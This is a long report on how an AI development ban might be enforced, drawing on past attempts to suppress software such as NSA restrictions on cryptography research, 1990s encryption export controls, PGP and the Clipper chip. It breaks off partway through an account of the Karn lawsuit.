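# Lessons from efforts to suppress software technologies for enforcing AI development bans

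## What an AI development ban would forbid, and why software is hard to suppress

An AI development ban is a law or treaty that forbids building artificial intelligence more capable than what already exists. These proposals cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and their supporters mostly fear that further progress could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Unlike a voluntary pause by companies, a ban would be binding and enforced through monitoring and penalties. No government has adopted one yet, but bills and draft treaties describe what one would look like.

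Past efforts to suppress software are the closest thing to practical experience with enforcing an AI development ban. Over about fifty years, governments and industries have tried to restrict cryptography, tools that break copy protection, pirated music and films, malware, spyware, and programs for mining cryptocurrency or hiding internet traffic. All of these spread as code or as knowledge, so anyone who has one copy can make another at almost no cost. A finished AI model is also a file, but producing it takes a large amount of specialised hardware, which writing an encryption program never did. Much of the disagreement over whether the software record applies to AI is about which of these two facts matters more.

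### What goes into a frontier model, and what comes out

Developers train an AI model by having computers process huge amounts of data and adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. The ingredients usually listed for training are compute (computing power), data and algorithms, but it also takes skilled people to put them together.

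Compute is the physical ingredient. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments could control it. Large clusters of AI chips are easy to spot, because they fill industrial buildings and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. And very few companies make the advanced ones, which gives regulators a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or small group of firms that the whole activity depends on. But finding a data centre does not show an inspector what its chips are computing.

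The quantities have grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the computing capacity of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Its chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

Owners of data and algorithms can keep them private for a while, but after publication anyone can copy them, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. People are easier to restrict. Nobody can duplicate an experienced researcher, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for frontier work. But skill is hard to measure from outside, and privacy and freedom of association limit how a state may track it.

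Training produces a model's weights, which are as easy to copy as any other file. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download. These 2.8 trillion numbers take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and fit on a consumer hard drive. Running the model well is harder. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. That is still far fewer than the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates a frontier model may need for its training.

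The physical bottleneck is therefore training, but an inspector would have to look for more than one large run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies use most of their development compute before the final run, on experiments, generating data and models they never release. Some of this work needs very little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them, and added up the compute each paper's experiments used. About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

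The catalogue covers ideas that worked, as their inventors described them, so it leaves out failed attempts. Scher also notes that many ideas that look good in small experiments disappoint at scale, and that finding out which ones hold up takes far more hardware. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants a halt to AI development. They had little reason to want to find that half the relevant research could be done on hardware small enough to hide in a cupboard, which makes the finding somewhat more believable.

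### Four things a law can forbid

"Banning a technology" can mean at least four things, which differ in what an authority must observe to enforce them.

| Target of the ban | What the law forbids | Example | What the authority must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Building the thing in the first place | An AI halt | Workshops; for AI, data centres and laboratories |
| Publishing | Spreading the knowledge of how to build it | US secrecy orders on patent applications | Papers and patents before they appear |
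| Possessing or sharing | Keeping, selling, exporting or posting copies | Export controls on encryption; suits over file sharing | Transfers between people, and what they store |
| Using | Running the software for a forbidden purpose | Copy protection; state bans on privacy software | What people do on their own machines |

Most of the historical cases belong in the lower rows. Governments and record companies acted after the encryption program or song already existed, so they were trying to stop people from distributing or running it. Some laws also forbade making certain software, such as tools that defeat copy protection. But a programmer can write such a tool on a laptop at home, so the police had no workshop to watch and in practice went after distribution.

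A halt on AI development starts from the top row. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, would stop large training runs but let people keep using existing models. Barnett argues for stopping development at training because deleting a model afterward is too late. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and once rivals know that a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove to them that every copy is gone.

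A ban must still address the other three targets. If better algorithms let people train dangerous models on less hardware, a ban on making them has to cover research and perhaps publication too. Scher's catalogue of 28 enforcement mechanisms includes prepublication review, in which an authority examines research before it appears, and chips that run only approved models. The nearest precedent Scher finds for the restricted chips is copy protection, which "has a poor track record". The software cases are therefore more relevant to the parts of a halt that deal with knowledge and copies than to the part that deals with chips.

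### Surveillance intensity, legal reach and failure modes

To compare cases as different as a song and a data centre, one needs to ask the same things of each.

Surveillance intensity is how much activity an authority must observe, and how closely, to detect violations. A reasonable measure combines the size of the smallest violation that matters with the depth of inspection needed to recognise it. To enforce a rule against training runs on 10,000 chips, an authority must watch a limited number of large buildings, but to enforce one against experiments on eight chips, it must know what happens in ordinary offices and university departments. The depth of inspection also varies, since an inspector may need to know only that a site exists, or also what kind of work its machines do, or even the content of that work.

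Legal reach means the people, companies and territories against which an authority can enforce its rule. One measure of it is the share of a necessary input held by parties bound by the rule. For AI hardware this share is unusually high. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data misses some owners. But a percentage can mislead because, as Barnett argues, the danger to a halt comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, and a small fraction of a very large stock may be enough for a forbidden training run.

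A failure mode is a way a restriction stops working, such as when copies leak, foreigners supply the same product, or voters and politicians lose interest. It is useful to measure how long the restriction held and whether anyone could repair it. Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and grades each by how reversible it is. Governments can recover if someone defeats the monitoring devices on chips. Recovery is difficult if chips spread widely to untracked owners, and almost impossible after the public release of a dangerous model.

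### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose that *n* people or organisations each hold a copy of something secret, and that each has a probability *q* of leaking it over some period, whether through theft, carelessness or conviction. If the holders act independently, the chance that nobody leaks is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 1%, the probability that the secret is kept is about 50% with 69 holders, 37% with 100, and under 1% with 500. If better security lowers *q* to 0.1%, the probability with 500 holders rises to about 61%. The formula counts a single leak as total failure, which is a fair assumption for software because one unprotected copy can supply everyone else.

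The 1% is an illustration. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates actual leak rates from three secrets that came out: the mass surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The rates range from about 4 to 250 in a million per person per year. At the lowest rate, a secret shared by 10,000 people has a 96% chance of staying secret for a year, and at the highest, 9%. The estimates are biased in both directions. Grimes deliberately overcounted the insiders (for PRISM, all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency), which lowers the rate, but looked only at secrets that failed, which raises it. These insiders also had reasons to keep quiet, whereas someone who holds a pirated film, or the weights of a model they believe everyone should have, may want to share it.

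Leaks can also help enforcers. A government that runs a forbidden AI project in secret risks leaks just as a company guarding its model weights does, and Scher counts whistleblowers among the most effective means of finding covert projects. The more people a project involves, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. This advantage may not last, because as AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will be in a position to report it.

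### The arithmetic of deterrence

A law that cannot physically prevent something has to make it a bad bet. The economist George Stigler, building on work by Gary Becker, set out the basic calculation. In Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the expected penalty is the probability of punishment times its size, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to $100. To a first approximation, people comply when

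probability of punishment × penalty > gain from the offence.

AI developers can be hard to deter because the potential gain is so large. Suppose a forbidden model would earn its builder $10 billion, which is plausible in an industry where OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion to deter the builder, and few companies could pay that. With a nine-in-ten chance, a fine of a little over $11 billion would be enough.

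In theory, an authority can make up for poor detection with harsher punishment, but only up to a point. Stigler observed that a thief who loses a hand for stealing five dollars may as well take five thousand. A halt that punished a slightly oversized training run as severely as an attempt at superintelligence would have the same problem. Evidence on ordinary crime also weighs against relying on harsher punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of the research, concludes that the chance of being caught deters far more than the severity of the sentence, and Nagin's *Deterrence* narrows this to the certainty of apprehension. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to corporations, let alone states.

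Stigler adds that the risk of detection grows with repeated offences. If each offence has a probability *p* of being detected, the chance of at least one detection in *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for *p* = 1% and a hundred offences is about 63%. A frontier AI project gives the authorities many more chances to detect it than someone who downloads one film, because it has to buy chips, hire specialists and pay for electricity month after month. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

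### Delay, rarity and elimination

A restriction can delay a technology, make it rarer, or eliminate it. People who say a ban "failed" often mean that it did not eliminate its target, but few bans do.

Britain's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself did poorly even at delaying its spread. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) recounts that Britain banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers moved both abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament finally repealed the bans as futile. The paper accepts that regulation may delay the economic effects of AI, but finds no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades.

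Most advocates of a halt nonetheless want a delay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most proposals envisage an end to the agreement, because a permanent one would give up the benefits of AI along with the risks. But a halt gets harder to maintain over time. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less computation, cuts the compute required by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If research continued, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today could be matched using ten chips after a little over six years at the slower rate, or about twenty months at the faster rate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar problem with hardware. In Gan's model of two rival countries, growing stocks of compute let a cheater catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves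 the other country less time to respond. In one worked example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months, though this figure depends on Gan's assumptions.

Debates about bans tend to overlook the possibility of making a technology rare without eliminating it. Kimi K3's weights are public and cannot be recalled, so a ban could no longer eliminate or delay the model. But the weights are of little use without chips, so a government that controlled the chip supply would still have some influence over how many people could run the model.

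## 1975–1982: The attempt to hold back cryptography research

In the mid-1970s there was hardly any civilian encryption software to suppress, so the first efforts targeted research papers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, had kept most advanced cryptography secret. When university researchers began publishing ciphers that the agency might be unable to break, its officials tried to restrict their work through arms-export law, patent law, control over research grants and a draft statute. They eventually settled for asking researchers to submit their papers voluntarily.

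### Why public-key cryptography alarmed the NSA

Two people using a conventional cipher must first share a secret key, which someone has to deliver safely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this. In their scheme each person has a pair of mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into RSA, a cipher that relied on the difficulty of factoring the product of two very large prime numbers.

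Government cryptologists had found the method behind RSA five years earlier and still considered it secret, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a history the NSA has since declassified. Their secrecy rules bound people with security clearances but could not stop outsiders from working out the same mathematics.

According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the NSA feared that foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break, realise that their existing ones were weak, or pick up clues to American codes. The last mattered because codes stayed in use for decades. Some American equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing machines to last until 2030. The historian David Kahn thought the agency overestimated how quickly other countries react.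 His *Cryptology Goes Public* (1979) points out that Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it.

Hellman argued that businesses were putting valuable records on computers and that leaving the records unprotected was itself a threat to national security. This puzzled Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in July 1977. As far as Inman knew, the only buyers of encryption besides governments were drug dealers.

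### The Meyer letter

That same month Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, about a symposium it was to hold at Cornell University in October. He warned that publishing and presenting papers on cryptography could violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require weapons exporters to have a government licence. Meyer wrote as an IEEE member and gave only a home address, but journalists at *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA.

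The regulations were broad enough to make the threat plausible. They covered cryptographic devices and "technical data" about them, and "export" included disclosing such data to a foreigner inside the United States. Kahn noted that, read literally, the regulations made it illegal to give a conference talk on cryptography without government approval.

Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought it was legal to publish the work. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that the lawyer promised the university would defend Hellman in court, but added that if he lost, "we can't go to jail for you." Two of Hellman's students had planned to present their own papers. On the lawyer's advice, Hellman presented them while the students stood beside him on stage, since Stanford could more easily justify paying a professor's legal bills than a student's. MIT temporarily stopped mailing out a paper on public-key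 cryptography. The government did not prosecute anyone.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), concluded that Meyer had acted alone. But according to Johnson, the NSA "hunted diligently" for a way to keep cryptography from going public, and Meyer had already been promoting the export-law idea to colleagues there. Meyer seems to have had no orders, but he was acting on a proposal that the agency was considering.

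In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the regulations were unconstitutional where they required private researchers to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The advice was not binding, and officials kept using the regulations in other fields. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes how the threat of sanctions under the regulations forced the removal of over a hundred unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego in August 1982. Evidently, a rule of doubtful legality could still deter people who did not want to test it in court.

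### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows applications to defence agencies, and must order an invention kept secret if the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security." The office cannot overrule that opinion or lift the order on its own.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that disclosing the device's principles to anyone except federal agents could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons or end date and mentioned no way to appeal. A group of inventors in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, received a similar order for a voice scrambler that they hoped to sell for about $100. Both cases caused a public outcry.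 The government withdrew the order against Davida in June 1978 and the one against the Seattle group in October.

Secrecy orders require very little surveillance because inventors give the government full descriptions of their work when they apply for patents. But the orders apply only to people who seek a patent. The NSA's director conceded that there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if Davida had published in an academic journal instead. Inventors who feared a secrecy order therefore had a reason to publish before applying for a patent.

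For inventors who did apply, secrecy orders were much harder to escape than Davida's quick release suggests. The House Committee on Government Operations found in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that between 4,100 and 5,100 orders had been in force at any time over the previous two decades. No court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate or whether the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945 and rejected ten of them.

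Secrecy orders could also remain in force after the need for secrecy had passed. In 1970 the Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles, partly because destroying 27,000 pounds of secret scrap would have required a special blast furnace, but the secrecy order on the tiles' patent application lasted until 1975. The manufacturer could keep selling to the military in the meantime, whereas Nicolai's intended customers were ordinary telephone and radio users. That difference may explain why the cryptography orders provoked a fight when thousands of others had not.

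### Review of research grants

The NSA also tried to influence research at the funding stage. In 1975 it told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, that only the NSA could legally fund work on cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for this claim. In 1977 the NSF agreed to send the NSA relevant proposals for comment, but said it would not accept a negative recommendation without reasons.

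The agency had already missed its best opportunity when it reviewed the grant application that led to RSA. Rivest had worded the application so generally that, in Johnson's account, the agency "did not spot the threat." This is a basic weakness of screening research at the proposal stage, since applicants often don't know yet what they will find.

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest, warning that openly publishing the likely results would harm national security. The NSA offered to fund the research instead. Adleman refused because he feared the agency would classify the work. The dispute reached the White House, which decided that the NSF and the NSA would both fund cryptography.

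The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December with a new condition. He had to report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest, whose grant came through only in September 1981, after the two sides had negotiated a milder version. In practice the condition depended on the researchers to recognise and report dangerous results.

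### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman's first choice had been a new law, and the NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with penalties of five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The bill never became law. Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade, and President Carter's administration was loosening the Pentagon's control over civilian cryptography. Some of the NSA's own staff preferred to do nothing because they thought a public debate would lead other countries to buy better ciphers.

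Inman then turned to persuasion. Faculty members he visited at Berkeley suggested finding an "honest broker," and he asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to convene a study group. It began work in 1980 with nine members, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Hellman and Davida took part. According to Diffie and Landau (2002), the NSA hoped the group would recommend legal restraints.

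The members first considered a compulsory scheme requiring authors to submit every paper on what the NSA defined as cryptography for prepublication review. They rejected it, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None had sought the security clearance that would have let them see the agency's evidence. They also expected researchers to cooperate more with a voluntary scheme.

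Under the plan they adopted, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals did not have to take part, and those that did could reject the agency's advice.

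Hellman, who had come to accept that the government had a legitimate security interest, voted for the plan. Only Davida dissented, arguing that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. He had told Kahn earlier that turning a theorem about the difficulty of computing problems into a cipher was "trivial," so a government that wanted to control cryptography would have to watch much of mathematics and computer science.

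### Forty-six papers

Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It judged two sensitive and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce nonetheless called the scheme a failure, and quoted the journalist James Bamford's verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it.

That verdict looks too harsh given Wallerstein's count. Cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a sizeable share even of two years' output. But some of the 46 may have come from institutions that were cooperating anyway, since MIT already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA. The count also leaves out the papers that authors kept back, and those who expected an objection had the most reason not to submit.

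Wallerstein credits unusual conditions for how smoothly the review ran. The field consisted of a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The NSA used cryptography every day, so its reviewers could recognize the few papers that mattered. Frontier AI research involves far more people, so it does not meet the first of these conditions.

Even so, the NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough could slip through, and that this would become more likely as more people entered the field. A rough calculation supports the worry. Suppose 4% of papers are sensitive, about the rate among the 46, and authors submit each of those with a probability of 90%. With 100 papers a year, the NSA would have about a 66% chance (0.9^4) of seeing every sensitive one. With 1,000 papers a year, the chance would be about 1.5% (0.9^40).

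The NSA also saw manuscripts only when the journals did, and by then the ideas were often already circulating. Hellman thought researchers who could not publish would "give 100 talks" first. Public-key cryptography and RSA, the two results that had most alarmed the agency, had been published years before the review began.

### How the review ended

The study group had proposed a two-year trial of the review, but a panel of the computing society ACM (1994) found it still running fourteen years later. A few authors had withheld papers at the NSA's request and others had made minor changes, but the panel saw no lasting harm to research. The NSA once helped Shamir and his colleagues get a secrecy order lifted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also describes the review as still in effect.

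Inman remembered it differently. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Both versions could be true if the procedure formally remained in place after most researchers had stopped using it. In either case, the scheme faded because cryptography grew, without a scandal or any court striking it down.

The review probably did little to delay the spread of strong encryption. Inman said foreign governments and companies took up the new ciphers far more slowly than he had feared, because "there was no demand" outside governments. The NSA had more influence over the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977. The agency pressed IBM, the designer, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker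 must try, so an exhaustive search became 256 times easier than with 64 bits. By the early 1990s, the standard was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. Weakening this default cipher required no surveillance of researchers, but it also left American banks with weaker encryption than they might have had.

Inman eventually came to agree with much of Hellman's view. After foreign hackers stole design data for the F-35 fighter jet, he said that in hindsight he would have asked how soon the researchers could get good encryption into general use. Diffie entered the Cryptologic Hall of Honor in 2020. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history centre, credits the 1976 paper with the ideas behind most security protocols in regular use.

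### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

The NSA's model for the stronger powers it wanted was the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data for information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

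The government tested this doctrine in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Although the article drew on publicly available sources, a federal district court in Wisconsin rejected the magazine's First Amendment defence and issued a preliminary injunction against publication. A newspaper then printed similar information, so the injunction no longer protected anything. The government asked the court to lift it, and the appeal ended without a ruling.

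No higher court therefore decided whether the state may classify an idea that a private citizen worked out alone. The case shows that one judge would stop publication when Congress had clearly authorised it. Congress had never done so for cryptography, which is why Pierce considered the arms regulations unconstitutional but thought that a narrow review law with proper safeguards could survive. The government has a stronger legal position against people who have agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's terms of employment against him even though his book contained no classified information. Most academic cryptographers had signed no such agreement, and courts did not rule until the 1990s on whether the government could restrict their source code.

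Even a firm ruling for the government would have done less for the NSA than for the nuclear authorities, because anyone who read the RSA paper needed only a computer to use the method. Building a bomb from the *Progressive* article still required plutonium or enriched uranium, and governments guarded both.

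## 1991–2000: Export controls on encryption software

Because its review of cryptography papers was voluntary, the US government had little power over research, but it still controlled exports. American companies needed a licence to sell encryption abroad, where large software firms made about half their sales. In the 1990s officials used their dependence on foreign sales to keep strong encryption out of mass-market software. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, under pressure from industry, Congress and European governments.

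Officials had expected strong encryption to spread eventually despite export controls. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, found that they mainly wanted to delay that spread and to learn from licence applications what companies were building. Senior intelligence officials accepted that cryptography would eventually reduce their ability to eavesdrop.

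### Encryption on the Munitions List

The United States controlled exports through two lists. The State Department ran the Munitions List, which was meant for weapons, and the Commerce Department ran a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Munitions List included any cryptographic device or software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality." A file-encryption program was therefore on the same list as missiles and tanks unless it qualified for an exemption.

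A company whose product stayed on the Munitions List needed State Department approval before exporting it. Officials there could take as long as they liked, refuse because a sale was against the national interest, and ignore foreign availability (whether the customer could buy the same thing from another country). No court could review their licensing decisions. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider foreign availability. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981) had recommended that the government restrict only cryptographic equipment that was significantly better than what foreigners already sold, but fifteen years later State Department officials were still free to disregard that test.

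The licensing procedure suited arms dealers better than software companies. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) point out that an exporter had to name the final customer, but software firms sold through layers of resellers and often had no idea who that was. Approval could also take months, longer than many businesses would wait for a purchase.

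Until 1983 every export of cryptography required its own licence. By the mid-1990s the State Department had exempted products that only checked identities or detected tampering, and it let banks use encryption of any strength for money transactions. But it also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption if they had an interface that let users add it. The controls made distributors cautious. Kerberos, a program for secure logins, checked users' identities, which was exempt, but it could also encrypt messages, so most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code and every instruction that called it. As far as the National Research Council knew, nobody had asked for a formal ruling on whether a version limited to identity checks would have needed a licence.

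### What a 40-bit key protected

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with the software industry that mass-market programs would get quick approval if they used either of two ciphers from RSA Data Security, RC2 and RC4, with keys of no more than 40 bits. To check a product, the State Department sent its maker some test data and a key, and the maker sent back the encrypted result. Another condition set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that two computers used to agree on a secret key. Few people outside the industry noticed this condition at the time, but it caused trouble in 2015.

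A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. The table is based on the speed of a single $83,000 graphics computer that an MIT undergraduate used to break a 40-bit message in January 1996.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 830,000 keys per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

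On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possibilities, and the student needed eight days. The previous summer, Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, had also taken eight days to break the same kind of message, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few parallel computers. The message he broke was a dummy order to the online shop of Netscape, which made the leading web browser. Doligez remarked that many people had access to that much computing power.

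The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and supposed that it came from political bargaining. The limit did not fully satisfy the NSA. As Diffie and Landau explain, an interception system must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. Even weak encryption hides the content for that long, so if a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the agency would have had trouble choosing what to keep.

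A fixed limit on key length also becomes outdated as computers improve. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in less than three days. A limit on the computation used to train an AI model would similarly become outdated because of algorithmic progress.

### Why American companies sold weak encryption at home

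No law limited the encryption that companies could sell inside the United States. They could have made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, and writing the second version would have cost little. But marketing, supporting and updating two versions was much more expensive, especially for software that ran on dozens of kinds of computer. The versions also had to work with each other, and foreign customers would know from the strong domestic version that theirs was inferior.

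Netscape made two versions of its browser. The boxed version sold in North America could use 128-bit keys, but the downloadable version was limited to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. Americans mostly chose the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, though the National Research Council expected many would not bother.

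Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to value the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one. The controls also required very little surveillance. A few dominant companies submitted their products for approval and then supplied the weak version to millions of people, so officials did not have to observe what anyone encrypted or even know who the users were. But controlling these companies only limited the encryption of customers who accepted whatever came with their software.

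### Pretty Good Privacy

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer who was new to cryptography and did not need export revenue, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A bill then before the Senate urged communications companies to ensure that the government could read their customers' messages, and Zimmermann wanted people to have PGP before such a law could pass. Friends posted it on American computer networks, and people in other countries soon had copies.

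A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether this amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. In January 1996 the government closed the case without charging anyone or giving a reason. Zimmermann never faced trial, so accounts of a collapsed prosecution are inaccurate. No court decided whether posting a program on an American network counts as exporting it.

Diffie and Landau suspect that a book influenced the decision. The MIT Press had printed PGP's complete source code (the instructions that programmers write and read) as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan. The First Amendment clearly protects books, and the government did not challenge this one. It maintained that only source code in electronic form needed an export licence. Anyone abroad could therefore buy the printed code and turn it back into a program, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe did so with a later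 version of PGP.

To prevent PGP's release, the government would have had to monitor every capable programmer with a modem. Zimmermann faced the threat of prison for years, but this did not remove the copies already in circulation. Still, most people kept sending unencrypted email. PGP was a separate program that both correspondents had to install and learn. The National Research Council judged that such products were less of a threat to eavesdroppers than encryption built into software people already used.

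### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to offer strong encryption that it could still decrypt. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced an encrypted telephone, the first marketed by a major corporation. Officials feared a mass market in telephones that police could not tap. On April 16, 1993, the White House proposed an alternative, a chip called Clipper that used a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. The cipher had about 17 million times as many possible keys as the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard in AT&T's original design.

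Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key needed for decryption. Each chip contained its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts, each useless alone, and gave one to each of two federal agencies. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for the conversation. Each chip then sent a block of data that identified the chip and contained the temporary key, encrypted with the permanent one. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could use this block to identify the chip, collect both parts of its permanent key, decrypt the temporary key and listen to the call.

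In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around this. The receiving chip worked only if the extra block passed a validity check, but the check was so short that a computer could try random blocks until one passed. Two people could then talk using the NSA's strong cipher while sending a block that was useless to police. The flaw was in the mechanism meant to guarantee police access, not in the cipher, and it would have helped precisely those users who were determined to evade a wiretap.

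Almost all the written comments the government received opposed the plan, according to the National Research Council, but officials adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T put the chip in its telephone. Private buyers had good reasons to avoid the chip. The cipher was classified, so outside experts could not inspect it, and keeping it secret more or less required special hardware, while most companies wanted software. Government purchasing had more success. In 1995 the Defense Department specified 750,000 encryption cards with the same cipher for its messaging system.

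Foreign buyers had even less reason to want a telephone whose keys American agencies held. An advisory panel to the US Commerce Department reported in 1998 that foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The claim was false, but Clipper had made it believable. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey of national policies by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposed escrow, found little support for escrow abroad. Reports about ECHELON, an American-led network for intercepting satellite and other commercial communications, then convinced European governments that they needed protection from American eavesdropping in particular.

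### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three men went to court to challenge the government's power to require a licence for publishing encryption source code, but none won a final judgment against the controls.

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. The department answered that the book did not need one but that a floppy disk containing the same code did. Karn sued. In March 1996 a federal district judge in Washington ruled for the government, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the Munitions List. On the First Amendment claim, the judge assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was regulating the disk for what it could do, not for any idea it expressed. In January 1997 the appeals court sent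 the case back without deciding whether the judge had been right, because authority over most encryption had just moved to the Commerce Department.

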